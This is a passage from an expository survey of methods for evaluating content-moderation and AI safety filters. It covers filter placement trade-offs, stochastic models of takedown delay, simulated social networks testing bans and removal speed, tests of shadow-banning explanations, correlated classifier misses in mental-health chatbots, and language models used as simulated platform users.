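The internal test used 1,250 prompts written by trained annotators, responses from GPT-4 and GPT-5.1, Microsoft's commercial filter Azure AI Content Safety, and human labels. The public version used 5,654 prompts from the ToxicChat dataset, responses from GPT-5, an open filter, and labels from AI models. In the table, "useful" is the share of prompts that received a harmless, relevant response, and "harmful" is the share that received a harmful one.

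| What the filter checks | Internal: useful | Internal: harmful | Public: useful | Public: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.0% | 3.7% | 95.8% | 1.3% |
| Prompt | 47.8% | 1.3% | 84.3% | 0.3% |
| Response | 85.7% | 2.4% | 92.6% | 0.6% |
| Both | 45.8% | 1.0% | 83.2% | 0.2% |

The options ranked in the same order in both versions. Of the three filtered options, checking only the response preserved the most useful answers, and checking both the prompt and the response let through the least harm. Hu and colleagues suggest that the chat model already handles many harmful prompts safely, so a filter on prompts blocks conversations that would have ended well.

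Part of this agreement was inevitable. A filter can only remove responses, so checking both the prompt and the response can never let through more responses, useful or harmful, than checking only one. The two versions could have disagreed only on how checking the prompt compares with checking the response. In both versions, checking the response preserved more useful answers, but the difference was 38 per 100 prompts in the internal test and eight per 100 in the public one.

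Hu and colleagues say the public result corroborates the internal one but does not replicate its rates. They changed the prompts, the chat model, the filter and the source of the labels, so there was no reason to expect similar percentages. The internal prompts also contained far more harmful material than ordinary traffic. It isn't possible to tell which change caused the gap between 38 and eight. The direction of the result stayed the same despite the four changes, so it is less likely to be a quirk of one filter or dataset. Both versions used single English prompts and chat models from OpenAI, so they provide little evidence about long conversations or AI agents.

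The study also shows that benchmark rates can be far from real ones. Microsoft replayed 150,454 real inputs from two days and compared checking both stages with checking only the response. Checking only the response reduced the share of blocked conversations by 42 percentage points on the internal benchmark, but by only 0.035 points on the real traffic, from 0.149% to 0.114%. The reduction on the benchmark was more than a thousand times as large, even though the researchers had access to the real system.

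An open model can also show the opposite effect from the closed model it stands in for, or no measurable effect. *Toward Agentic Governance* (2026) measured how often AI agents in public forums declined to intervene when a challenge was visible to them and when it was not. All five closed-model set-ups declined more often when the challenge was visible. Two of the four open models declined less often when it was visible, and the other two intervened nearly every time, so they had no room to show an effect.

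## Modelling the safety system as a random process

Researchers who know only a safety system's outcomes, such as when posts appeared and disappeared, can use a stochastic model, which represents the whole system with a few probabilities. They can't build a stand-in from open components, because that requires a counterpart for each part of the closed system, and the dates don't show which parts were involved.

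### What the probabilities keep and discard

Researchers can model how a platform removes scam posts without knowing how its classifiers, user reports and reviewers work. Suppose the platform removes 20% of the remaining scam posts every day. Each post then has a 51% chance of lasting three days ($0.8^3$) and an 11% chance of lasting ten. If users post 1,000 new scams a day, the number online settles at 5,000. At a daily removal rate of 40%, it would settle at 2,500.

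The model leaves out the reasons for removal, so it shows what a 40% removal rate would achieve, but not whether the platform would need more reviewers or better detection to reach it.

The model also treats all scams as interchangeable, but a real classifier may catch a familiar scam within seconds and never catch a new one. Ignoring this difference has little effect on a rough count of scams online, but it can badly distort a calculation of what happens to the same user or post over time.

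### Fitting a takedown delay

Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Delayed takedown of illegal content on social media makes moderation ineffective*, used such a model to study how removal speed affects the spread of illegal content. They assumed that an illegal item has the same chance of removal every day, however old it is. The share of items still online after $t$ days is then

$$P(t) = e^{-t/\tau}$$

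where $\tau$ is the expected takedown delay in days. An item survives each day with probability $e^{-1/\tau}$. If $\tau$ is 6, that is 85%.

To estimate $\tau$, the researchers took statements of reasons from the DSA Transparency Database for 2024 and subtracted the date of each post from the date of its removal. They used only statements in which the platform gave illegality as the ground. The table shows their estimates for five platforms. The last column comes from a second fit, which gives more weight to items that stayed up for a long time.

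| Platform | Expected delay | Still up after 30 days | Expected delay, fitted to the slow cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 6 days | 0.7% | About 1,760 days |
| Facebook | 31 days | 38% | About 560 days |
| Instagram | 87 days | 71% | About 490 days |
| Snapchat | 136 days | 80% | About 520 days |
| YouTube | 286 days | 90% | About 1,130 days |

The percentages describe only items that the platform eventually removed, because the database contains no others. Suppose users post 1,000 illegal videos. The platform removes 100 of them after an average of six days and never finds the other 900. A researcher using the database would estimate that fewer than 1% of illegal videos last a month, when 90% do.

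The second fit also changes the ranking, moving TikTok from the fastest platform to the slowest, so a constant chance of removal doesn't describe its data. The distributions have *heavy tails*, meaning that far more items stay up for a very long time than the exponential curve predicts. Truong and colleagues suggest that old items have few viewers left to report them, so their chance of removal falls with age.

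Differences in expected delay between items would also produce heavy tails. Suppose 90% of items have an expected delay of 2 days and the other 10% have one of 400 days. The average is about 42 days, and 9% of the items are still up after 30 days and 4% after a year. If all items had the same constant chance of removal and the same average delay, 49% would still be up after 30 days and almost none after a year. Truong and colleagues found large differences when they fitted a model to each type of illegal content separately. The expected delay ranged from 12 to 2,362 days on YouTube and from 1 to 54 days on TikTok.

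Some of the tail may also come from defects in the database, such as registration dates in place of post dates. The estimates rest on the few removals that cite illegality, only 8,613 of 488 million statements on Facebook. Delays for these removals may differ from delays for illegal content that a platform removed under its terms.

### Simulating how posts spread

A late removal may prevent little harm, because most posts lose their audience quickly. To measure the effect of delay, Truong and colleagues needed to model how posts spread as well as how they disappear. They used SimSoM, a simulated social network that Truong, Lou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas*.

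SimSoM contains 10,006 accounts, connected by about 1.8 million follower links taken from real Twitter data. Each account has a feed with the 15 most recent messages from the accounts it follows. When a user is active, there is an even chance that they post something new or reshare a message from their feed. The chance that they choose message $m$ is

$$P(m) = \frac{a_m e_m r_m}{\sum_j a_j e_j r_j}$$

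Here $a_m$ is the message's appeal, from 0 to 1, $e_m$ is the number of times the user's friends have shared it, and $r_m$ is its recency, which falls with the message's age $t$ as $e^{-0.4t^{0.4}}$.

Suppose a feed contains three messages:

| Message | Appeal | Shares by friends | Age in steps | Chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 31% |
| B | 0.2 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| C | 0.5 | 2 | 32 | 19% |

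Message B is the least appealing but has the best chance, because four friends have shared it. Message C is as appealing as A and has twice as many shares, but its chance is lower because it is older.

The 2019 paper used SimSoM to study fake accounts. When each real user had a 10% chance of following each fake account, the average quality of messages in real users' feeds fell by more than half. The simulation also counted views, which outsiders can rarely do. Views outnumbered reshares by roughly ten to one, so a study that counts only reshares will miss most of a message's audience.

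For the takedown study, Truong and colleagues added illegal content and its removal:

1. They gave each account an activity level based on real Twitter data, so that most accounts post rarely and a few post constantly.
2. They made 10% of accounts high-risk. About 9% of these accounts' new messages are illegal, compared with 0.1% for the other accounts, which gives 1% overall.
3. In each step, which represents a day, accounts post and reshare. Users find illegal messages as appealing as legal ones.
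4. Each illegal message survives the step with probability $e^{-1/\tau}$. If it doesn't, it disappears from every feed.
5. The simulation runs until the share of illegal content in feeds stabilises.

The paper compares three results across 70 simulation runs without removals and 70 runs for each delay. *Impressions* count how often users see illegal content, and *reach* counts how many different users see any. The paper's "prevalence" is the share of illegal content in feeds after moderation, which resembles Meta's use of the word.

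### What faster removal achieves in the simulation

Removal reduced all three measures by 95% to 100% when the expected delay was less than nine hours, but it reduced impressions and reach by only about 60% when the delay was one day. At 46 days, the effect on prevalence was negligible. The delays fitted for Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube are all longer than that, which is why the paper's title calls late moderation ineffective.

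A simpler calculation helps to explain the pattern. Suppose a post's audience fades at a constant rate, with an average lifetime of $L$ days, and the platform removes it after an expected delay of $\tau$ days. Removal then prevents a share

$$\frac{L}{L+\tau}$$

of the views. A reduction of 60% at one day implies that $L$ is about 1.5 days. With that lifetime, a delay of 46 days would prevent only 3% of views. By then, hardly anyone would have seen the post anyway.

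The result therefore depends on how quickly posts fade, which differs greatly between platforms. SimSoM imitates networks such as Twitter, where users follow each other and posts fade quickly, while people may find a YouTube video through search months later. *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, 2023) cites an estimate that the half-life of a post is 24 minutes on Twitter and 8.8 days on YouTube. A half-life of 8.8 days gives an $L$ of about 13 days. With YouTube's expected delay of 286 days, removal would still prevent only about 4% of views. So the conclusion that YouTube's removals come too late seems fairly robust, provided the fitted delay is right.

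The exact figures for short delays are less reliable. For a nine-hour delay, the simple formula gives a reduction of 80%, while the simulation gives about 95%. The difference may come partly from the simulation's one-day steps. About 37% of illegal messages survive the first step when the expected delay is one day, and about 7% when it is nine hours. The simulated reductions, about 60% and 95%, are close to the shares that don't survive. A simulation with hourly steps would show whether this is a coincidence.

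In another model, the steep decline comes much earlier. Truong and colleagues cite work on viral misinformation by Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues, in which removal within 30 minutes reduced prevalence by 93.8% and removal after four hours reduced it by 55.6%. Both models support the claim that early removal prevents much more harm than late removal, but they differ on whether "early" means minutes or hours, so a regulator shouldn't base a specific deadline on either.

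To test some of their assumptions, Truong and colleagues varied the share of high-risk accounts, the amount of illegal content and the structure of the network. They found no significant change in how much removal reduced prevalence, but most of these checks used only 10 or 20 runs per setting and could have missed small effects. The checks also left several influential assumptions unchanged, including that illegal content is as appealing as other posts and that the chance of detection is constant. If users find illegal content more appealing, the simulation understates the harm caused by delay. The model also leaves out users who change their behaviour after a removal.

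The researchers calibrated the model on real takedown delays and real Twitter activity, but they didn't validate the predicted reductions against a platform that had changed its removal speed. *If It Looks Like a User* (2026) points out that researchers rarely check such simulators against the results of real interventions.

Even if the predictions are accurate, a legal deadline may not deliver the benefit. A deadline normally starts when someone notifies the platform, and most platforms already report a median response time of less than 24 hours from then. If those reports are right, most of the delay comes before notification, so better detection would help more than a stricter deadline. A very short deadline could also lead to more wrongful removals, because reviewers would have less time to decide whether a post is illegal.

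### Would removal after 24 hours help?

Schneider and Rizoiu studied a similar question without simulating individual users. They used a *self-exciting process*, in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. Seismologists use such processes to model earthquakes and their aftershocks. On social media, a post leads to replies and reshares, which lead to more.

If $n$ is the average number of posts that a harmful post triggers directly, those posts trigger $n^2$ more, and so on. When $n$ is below 1, the cascade dies out after an average total of

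$$1 + n + n^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-n}$$

posts, including the first. If the platform removes every harmful post at time $\Delta$ after publication, each one triggers only $n_\Delta$ others. The share of harm that removal prevents is therefore

$$1 - \frac{1-n}{1-n_\Delta} = \frac{n - n_\Delta}{1 - n_\Delta}$$

To calculate $n_\Delta$, researchers need to know how many of the reactions to a post arrive late. Schneider and Rizoiu assumed that the rate of reactions falls as a power of time, which is much slower than exponential decay. The share of direct reactions still to come at time $\Delta$ is

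$$\left(\frac{c}{c+\Delta}\right)^{\theta}$$

where $c$ is 30 seconds and $\theta$ measures how fast people forget a post. They estimated the parameters from tweets posted in the second half of 2022, about 479,000 with the hashtag #climatescam and 279,000 with #americafirst or #americansfirst. The table gives their typical values, with the middle three rows calculated from the formulas.

| | #climatescam | #americafirst |
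|---|---|---|
| Posts triggered directly ($n$) | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Half-life of reactions | 7.5 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Direct reactions still to come after 24 hours | 14% | 19% |
| Average cascade without removal | 4.0 posts | 1.8 posts |
| Average cascade with removal at 24 hours | 2.8 posts | 1.6 posts |
| Harm prevented | 29% | 13% |

Removing posts at 24 hours prevents more harm for #climatescam, even though reactions to its posts arrive faster. Its posts trigger more reactions, which in turn trigger others, so preventing one late reaction prevents a larger cascade. Schneider and Rizoiu conclude that moderators should prioritize the most viral harmful posts, and that a 24-hour limit can be useful even on Twitter.

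This conclusion depends on the assumption that the rate of reactions falls as a power law. If it fell exponentially, practically no reactions to #climatescam would remain after 24 hours, which is about 190 half-lives, and late removal would prevent almost nothing. The assumption is reasonable because power laws often fit social media data better than exponentials. But most reactions arrive within hours and probably dominate the fit, so the estimate for later days is uncertain.

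The assumed tail also helps explain a disagreement with the SimSoM study. For #climatescam, Schneider and Rizoiu's formulas imply that removal after 46 days would still prevent 14% of the harm, while SimSoM shows almost no effect at that delay. The studies measure different things (posts triggered and content in feeds), but their treatment of old posts probably accounts for much of the gap. Data on how many people react to month-old posts would help settle the disagreement.

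The 29% reduction also depends on the platform finding every harmful post in the cascade and removing each one 24 hours after publication. If it removes only the first post, the reduction falls to about 10%. In the model, the 24 hours start at publication, which is stricter than a deadline that starts at notification. Schneider and Rizoiu describe 24 hours as the current EU limit, but the Digital Services Act sets no fixed number of hours and requires only timely decisions.

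Nobody judged whether individual tweets were harmful. Schneider and Rizoiu assumed that harmful and harmless posts on a topic spread in the same way, so their estimates describe discussions under the hashtags, which may include posts arguing against the slogan.

### Testing whether shadow bans were bugs

Researchers can also use a stochastic model to test a company's explanation of its system. *Shadow banning* means limiting the visibility of a user's posts without telling the user. In July 2018, Twitter denied doing this and attributed some apparent cases to bugs. In *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2020) expressed this explanation as a random model and checked whether it fitted the data.

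In April 2020, researchers collected more than 2.5 million Twitter profiles and tested each active one for three restrictions. Twitter might leave a user out of search suggestions or search results, or hide their tweets behind a notice that the tweet was unavailable. The researchers counted a user as banned if at least one restriction applied. They may have missed other kinds of restriction, but each positive result came with evidence that a person could check.

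The researchers started from several kinds of account and followed chains of replies and retweets to find the users connected to them. The share of banned users was 2.34% around randomly chosen accounts, 1.97% around suspected bots, 0.74% around celebrities and 0.50% around members of the French parliament.

Le Merrer and colleagues then compared two models of the groups around the randomly chosen accounts:

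- In the *bug model*, every user has the same 2.34% chance of a ban, regardless of who else has one.
- In the *contagion model*, every user has a 1.5% chance of a ban at the start, and each of these bans then spreads to each neighbour with a probability of about 9.6%. A neighbour is someone the user has interacted with.

Both models produce about the right total number of bans, but they distribute them differently. In one group of 703 users, the bug model predicts about 16 bans, but about 319 users (45%) were banned. The probability of this under the bug model is about $10^{-315}$. Other large groups had too few bans to fit the model. Across the whole sample, 9.3% of banned users' neighbours were also banned, about four times the share that the bug model predicts.

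The contagion model fitted better. Observations with a very low predicted probability were 5.35 times as common under the bug model. Part of this advantage arose because Le Merrer and colleagues had chosen the contagion model's parameters to match the share of banned neighbours. However, other evidence also contradicts the hypothesis that bans are uniformly random bugs. On a set of profiles in which half the users were banned, a classifier predicted which users were banned with 81% accuracy from public features such as the number of tweets and friends. If bans were random, its accuracy would have been about 50%.

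The test rules out a bug that affects every user independently and with equal probability, but real bugs need not behave that way. For example, a faulty spam filter might react to a phrase that is popular in one community and restrict hundreds of people who talk to each other. Such a bug would produce the kind of cluster that the researchers found.

The contagion model may fit better simply because people who break the same rule interact more often, so the better fit doesn't show that bans spread from one user to another. Researchers would need other evidence, such as the order in which the bans appeared, to distinguish between a clustered bug, a deliberate policy and ordinary enforcement against groups of rule-breakers. Le Merrer and colleagues had only a single snapshot, and they list studying changes over time as future work.

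### The danger of assuming independence

The bug model failed because it treated neighbouring users' bans as independent. Researchers can easily make the same assumption about a classifier's errors, with worse consequences.

Suppose a detector in a chat service catches 60% of messages from users in distress, and each user sends five such messages. If the errors are independent, the chance that the detector misses all five is $0.4^5$, or about 1%, so it catches at least one message from about 99% of users. But a detector with the same miss rate per message could miss every message from 40% of users, perhaps because they never use the words it looks for. It would then catch only 60% of users, no matter how many messages they send.

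Real detectors probably fall somewhere between these extremes. The table compares four invented patterns, all with a catch rate of 60% per message.

| Catch rate per message | Users caught within 5 messages | Users caught within 20 messages |
|---|---|---|
| 60% for every user | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 90% for half the users, 30% for the others | 92% | Nearly 100% |
| 95% for 60% of users, 7.5% for the others | 73% | 92% |
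| 100% for 60% of users, 0% for the others | 60% | 60% |

If the detector catches each message from user $i$ with probability $p_i$, the share of users it misses over $k$ messages is the average of $(1-p_i)^k$. This equals the share calculated from the average catch rate if $k = 1$ or all users have the same $p_i$, and is larger otherwise. Assuming that users are alike when they differ therefore makes the detector look better over several messages than it is.

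If catch rates are spread evenly across users from 0% to 100%, the detector misses a share $1/(k+1)$ of users after $k$ messages. That is 4.8% after 20 messages, compared with about one in a million if every message had an independent 50% chance of being caught. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) analyses the same effect in AI models that attempt mathematics problems repeatedly. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. The average over many problems falls only as a power of that number, because the model almost never solves a few very hard problems.

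Some evidence suggests that misses cluster by how people write. In *TherapyProbe* (2026), three mental health chatbots passed tests in which a user stated suicidal thoughts directly, but all three failed when simulated users revealed them indirectly over several messages. Someone who writes indirectly in one message will probably do so in the next, so more messages may not give the system many more chances to detect the risk.

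Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) describe a real case in *Beyond Simulations*, an audit of 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot. One user had explained a private code in which shapes, symbols and colours stood for self-harm and levels of risk. When the user later wrote only in this code, the safety classifier missed the messages. Sending more of them wouldn't have made detection more likely. The chat model, however, interpreted the code correctly and offered crisis resources.

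Researchers shouldn't assume that a safety system's components fail independently. Suppose a classifier and a chat model each miss 10% of conversations about self-harm. If their errors are independent, 1% of those conversations get past both, but if they miss the same conversations, 10% do. To find the actual rate, researchers must measure how often the second component catches what the first one missed.

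Stamatis and colleagues had an AI judge search Ash conversations for signs of suicide risk or self-harm. Clinicians then reviewed conversations that the judge had flagged but the classifier had missed, and confirmed 80 cases. The chat model had provided crisis resources in 77 of them, so it missed 3, or 3.8% (Wilson interval 1% to 10%). The classifier's misses and the chat model's misses clearly don't overlap much, at least among the cases that the judge found.

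But the judge could also miss risky conversations. It and the chat model are both language models, so a message too indirect for one may be too indirect for the other. The clinicians would never have seen a conversation that both missed. To check for this, clinicians also read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts. They found six that involved suicide risk or self-harm. The judge had flagged all six, and the chat model had provided crisis resources in each. This is reassuring, but with only six cases, the 95% interval for the judge's catch rate runs from 54% to 100%. Several members of the team also work for Slingshot AI, the company that makes Ash.

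Outside researchers can test whether a detector's errors cluster by user if they have several messages from each user, or can write several in the style of each simulated user. They measure the catch rate per message, use it to calculate how many users the detector would miss completely if its errors were independent, and compare that with the actual number. For example, if the detector catches 60% of messages and 200 users each send five, it should miss about two users completely if its errors are independent. If it misses 30, the researchers should report the observed share of users caught instead of calculating it from the rate per message.

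## Simulating how users respond to the safety system

A fixed daily chance of removal describes what a platform does to posts, but not how people respond. Someone whose post disappears may rephrase it, a banned user may open a new account, and people who used to reshare that user's posts may share something else.

Old data can't show how people would have reacted to a ban that never happened. Researchers often estimate the effect of banning an account by taking a record of past activity, deleting everything the account contributed, and counting the harmful content that remains. This *static estimate* assumes that the ban wouldn't have changed anyone else's behavior. Suppose people reshared misinformation 1,000 times in a month, and 400 of those reshares were of one account's posts. Deleting them leaves 600, a reduction of 40%. But if the people who shared those posts had replaced a quarter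 of the 400 reshares with misinformation from other accounts, 700 would have remained, a reduction of only 30%.

An agent-based simulation can give a *dynamic estimate* instead. The ban takes effect during the simulation, and the simulated users then choose from what is left in their feeds.

### Building and running a simulation

The work has five steps:

1. *Set the behaviour rules.* Decide what simulated users can do and what each choice depends on. If they can only post and reshare, none of them will ever open a second account after a ban, however common that is in reality.
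2. *Calibrate.* Adjust the parameters until the output matches observed data, such as the number of posts per user.
3. *Validate on data held back.* Compare the output with observations that played no part in the calibration, for example by calibrating on the first six months of a dataset and checking the next three. The best check is the effect of a real measure, such as a past wave of bans.
4. *Run the simulation with and without the measure on the same simulated network.* Repeat this on many networks and average the differences.
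5. *Vary the assumptions.* Change the uncertain rules one at a time and see whether the conclusion survives.

Using the same network for both runs makes the comparison much more precise, because networks differ by chance. If results vary between networks with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the two runs on one network have a correlation of $r$, the average difference over $n$ networks has a standard error of

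$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(1-r)}{n}}$$

With $\sigma = 0.05$ and 30 unrelated networks for each condition ($r = 0$), the standard error is 0.013, so researchers couldn't distinguish an effect of 0.016 from chance. If the conditions share the same 30 networks and $r = 0.9$, the standard error falls to 0.004, and researchers could detect the same effect clearly.

### Banning five accounts on a simulated Twitter

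In *If It Looks Like a User*, Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues used this approach to compare static and dynamic estimates of a ban's effects. They extended SimSoM, the simulated network from the takedown-delay study, and calibrated it on Italian tweets about COVID-19 vaccines from December 2020 to November 2021. The data contain 819,952 posts and reshares by 74,234 users. The researchers classified an item as low-quality if the website it linked to had a reliability score below a threshold.

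An optimisation program tried many combinations of parameters, kept those that best reproduced how active users were and how activity changed from day to day, and then tried similar combinations to find better ones. A separate search through 5,040 combinations set the mix of content. In the best combination, 18% of simulated users post mainly low-quality material and 82% post mainly high-quality material.

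The researchers then ran the simulation 50 times, each time on a new network of 90,000 accounts. About 73,000 of these accounts were active during the 306 simulated days.

| | Real data | Simulation (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Posts and reshares | 819,952 | 973,539 |
| Active users | 74,234 | 72,915 |
| Original posts, as a share of all actions | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| Share of items that anyone reshared | 12.2% | 11.3% |
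| Inequality of activity between users (Gini coefficient) | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Actions by the median user | 1 | 3 |
| Median time from a post to its first reshare | 0.1 hours | 4.9 hours |

Some of the agreement was inevitable because the simulation was calibrated to match users' activity and the daily totals. The median user differs because the real dataset contains only tweets with certain keywords, while the simulation records everything a user does.

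The difference in response time is more serious. On Twitter, half of the first reshares came within about six minutes, but simulated users act one after another, so they can't react that fast. Verdolotti and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter for their question, because they measure daily averages over 120 days. That is reasonable, but the simulation is unsuitable for comparing removal after ten minutes with removal after two hours. It also contains no news, so it couldn't reproduce the surge in tweets when Italy suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine in March 2021.

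The researchers also checked whether removing users had similar effects in the real and simulated data. They ranked users with four methods for finding the main spreaders of misinformation, deleted them in that order, and tracked how many reshares of low-quality content remained. With all four methods, the remaining reshares declined at similar rates in the real and simulated data. In the real data, the five most influential spreaders accounted for about 65% of low-quality reshares one day after a reference date and about 40% after 120 days, and the simulation showed a similar decline.

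For the main experiment, they used 30 networks of 50,000 accounts. On day 186, they banned the five accounts each method ranked highest and let the simulation continue. For the static estimate, they took the run without a ban on the same network and deleted what those five accounts had done after day 186. The table shows how much the average daily share of low-quality content fell, so a reduction of 0.075 means 7.5 percentage points.

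| Ranking method | Static reduction | Dynamic reduction | Overestimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TASH-Index (how widely others reshare a user's recent posts) | 0.075 | 0.059 | 0.016 (0.009 to 0.024) |
| Random forest (a model trained on user behaviour) | 0.074 | 0.066 | 0.009 (0.002 to 0.016) |
| Number of low-quality reshares | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.000 (−0.008 to 0.009) |
| Similarity to other users' resharing | 0.003 | 0.004 | −0.002 (−0.012 to 0.011) |

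With the TASH-Index, the remaining users reshared low-quality posts from other accounts instead, which cancelled about 21% of the reduction that the static estimate predicted. With the random forest, the loss was about 12%, but the evidence for it is weaker because the p-value was 0.050, which is borderline even before correcting for the four methods tested. The other two methods chose accounts whose removal made hardly any difference, so users had little to compensate for.

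Users' reactions mattered more for the number of links through which low-quality content passed from one user to another, which fell by 36% in the static estimate for the TASH-Index but by only 11% in the dynamic one. So a ban can noticeably improve the content people see while most of the routes that spread misinformation survive or re-form.

### The charge of circularity

Simulated users in SimSoM reshare something from their feeds whenever they are active and set to share, so when an account is banned, they share other posts instead, as expected. Critics could say that this finding is just an assumption the researchers built into the simulation.

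Verdolotti and colleagues reply that they fitted the mix of low- and high-quality content to real data instead of choosing it. They also didn't decide in advance who the main spreaders would be, since this emerges from users' activity, their network position and the contents of their feeds. Finally, they note that the ranking methods found similarly influential users in the real and simulated data, although they hadn't calibrated the simulation to achieve this.

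These replies are convincing about who spreads misinformation, but they don't cover how people react to a ban. Suppose 100 people each reshare two posts a day from the same account. They may like sharing two posts a day, whatever the source, or they may only want to share that account's posts. Both explanations fit the data from before a ban equally well. After the ban, they would make 200 reshares a day under the first explanation and none under the second. The real data contained no ban to compare with, and the removal curves used to validate the simulation were themselves static estimates.

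For the same reason, the paper's evidence doesn't fully support its advice to treat static estimates as an upper bound. The remaining users in the simulation can find substitutes, but they can't leave the platform in protest or become more careful because they fear a ban. If enough real users did either, the effect of a ban would exceed the static estimate.

Researchers could properly test the simulation against a platform's past mass ban. They would calibrate it on the months before the ban, simulate the ban, and compare the predicted reaction with the real one. Until then, they can vary the rule that produces the reaction, for example by letting a share of a banned account's followers stop resharing. Varying the network would also be useful, because its accounts follow only three others on average, compared with about 180 in the original version of SimSoM, and people with more sources may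 find substitutes more easily. Verdolotti and colleagues expect the size of the effect to differ between networks but think the compensation will recur on other platforms with feeds.

### Simulating moderators and their policies

Researchers can also simulate moderators. On Reddit, volunteer moderators work through a shared queue of reported posts, and outsiders would need intrusive tracking software to watch them. *Modeling the Modqueue* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2024) simulated the queue instead. Teams of two to ten moderators handled 100 reports, each taking five time steps. Every moderator saw the reports in the same order, and had a 60% chance of choosing the top unfinished one and otherwise chose the next one.

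Moderators often picked a report that a colleague was already reviewing. On average, the teams took 2.7 times as long as they would have with a perfect division of labour. A team of ten took 208 steps instead of 50. When each moderator saw the reports in a different random order, the teams finished 54% faster on average.

The delay for large teams follows almost directly from the selection rule. If everyone chooses one of the top two unfinished reports, no more than two reports are under review at once, so in a team of ten, at least eight moderators are duplicating someone else's work. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan based the rule on research into how people read search results, not on data from Reddit, and they state that their figures don't represent Reddit's real performance. Their simulation identifies a plausible problem and a remedy that would be easy for Reddit to try, but it can't show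 how much time real moderators waste. Asking moderators how they choose reports would be a good first step toward estimating that.

In *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation*, Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues (2026) studied a whole platform's policy by simulating 10,000 users who write posts of varying harmfulness. A moderator can ignore, demote or remove each post, or warn or ban its author. The researchers took the typical effects of these measures from studies of real platforms. For example, a warning makes a user's later posts about 10% less harmful, while a removal reduces both their harmfulness and their number by about 20%.

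The researchers compared fixed rules with *feedback controllers*, which work like a thermostat. A controller measures the platform's harmfulness, activity and engagement at each step, compares them with target values, and chooses interventions that should bring them closer. They scored each policy by its squared deviations from the three targets, so a lower score is better. The best controller scored 0.061 and the best fixed rule 0.315. Removing every post above a set level of harmfulness scored 0.645, worse than the 0.462 for no moderation.

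This last result depends on values as much as on facts, because the score counts lost activity and lost engagement as heavily as harm. A regulator who cared mostly about harm would prefer removal to doing nothing. The controllers were also given the probabilities of each measure's effects, which no real platform has. Tessa and colleagues assumed that these effects never fade and that users don't influence each other, which probably favours repeated mild measures. Their simulation is useful for exploring how a policy's ranking changes with its goals, but it can't predict how much harm a real platform would prevent by installing such a controller.

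### Language models as users of a simulated platform

All these simulations reduce a user to a few numbers. A language model can read a post and write a reply, so many researchers now use one to play each user. This lets them test safety measures that depend on wording, such as warning messages.

In *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations*, Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti (2025) gave a language model profiles of users with different personalities and backgrounds. They ran each simulation in parallel with and without moderation, using the same random seed so that a user's text would differ between the runs only if what the user had read or experienced differed. They chose an uncensored model because one trained to refuse toxic requests would simulate toxic users poorly.

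The choice of instructions still made a large difference. The researchers compared the distribution of toxicity in the simulated posts with that in real Reddit comments, using a measure that is 0 when the two are identical. The result was 1.37 when the instructions didn't mention toxic language, 0.57 when they openly permitted it, and 0.07 when they told the model to adjust its toxicity to the user and the situation. The researchers used the last version. The simulation also exaggerated the effect of personality. The correlation between agreeableness and toxicity was −0.32 among simulated users, compared with −0.18 among real users.

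In simulations by Fidone and colleagues, banning users after their second toxic post or comment cut total toxicity by about half, but it also removed 45% of all content, much of it harmless. Personalised warnings reduced toxicity by at most 11%, and not at all in one of the five runs. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't compared how the simulated users reacted to moderation with how real people do.

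The ban results assume, unlike those from SimSoM, that a simulated user who would have replied to a banned user's post doesn't look for another post, so the reply disappears. If real users do look for substitutes, these results overstate both the benefit of a ban and the loss of harmless content.

*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few papers to compare a simulation with a real experiment. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini play 13,835 Twitter users, who each read 20 feeds of 40 real tweets. In some feeds, they replaced two or four tweets with posts from reliable news outlets. They compared the effect with that of a field experiment on YouTube that showed people more news.

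| | Increase in news, as a share of the feed | Increase in news, as a share of what users engaged with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, two news posts | 4.9 points | 6.6 points | 1.33 |
| Simulation, four news posts | 9.9 points | 11.0 points | 1.11 |
| Real YouTube users | 12.0 points | 16.3 points | 1.36 |

Comparing the ratios is a weak test of the simulation, though Li and colleagues describe them as closely aligned. Users who clicked on posts at random would already have a ratio of 1. The simulated condition with four news posts is the closest in size to the real one but has the less similar ratio. And the YouTube experiment measured which videos people watched, while the simulation counted likes, comments, reposts and follows.

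Moving the same two news posts to the top of the feed had the largest effect in the simulation, raising engagement with news about sevenfold. This matters for safety systems because platforms also limit harmful posts by ranking them lower. But in an unmodified feed, simulated users directed 70% of their engagement at the first three posts. People also favour the top of a feed, but they scroll through it, whereas a language model receives all 40 posts as one long text and may neglect the later ones. Li and colleagues therefore warn against relying on the size of the effect. Such a simulation would probably also exaggerate how well demoting harmful posts works.

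Language models can still add something simpler models lack. *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026) compared several simulators on three chains of hateful posts from Bluesky and one harmless chain of similar size. Only the version with many different language-model users distinguished the hateful chains from the harmless one, and making the users alike changed the toxicity results more than any other simplification tested. Four chains are too few to show that this holds generally.

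Many studies check such simulations only by asking people whether the posts look plausible, or by comparing overall statistics. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) calls this a validation crisis and recommends comparing simulated users with what the same real users did. Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025), in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, tested imitations of X users in English and German and concluded that researchers should validate a simulation in the setting they fitted it for. Even so, researchers need to know how much the real platform varies. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) compares a simulated forum with 30 separate 30-day periods from Voat, a real forum. If the simulation differs from an average month no more than real months differ from each other, that measure gives no reason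 to reject it.

### Language models as test users of chatbots

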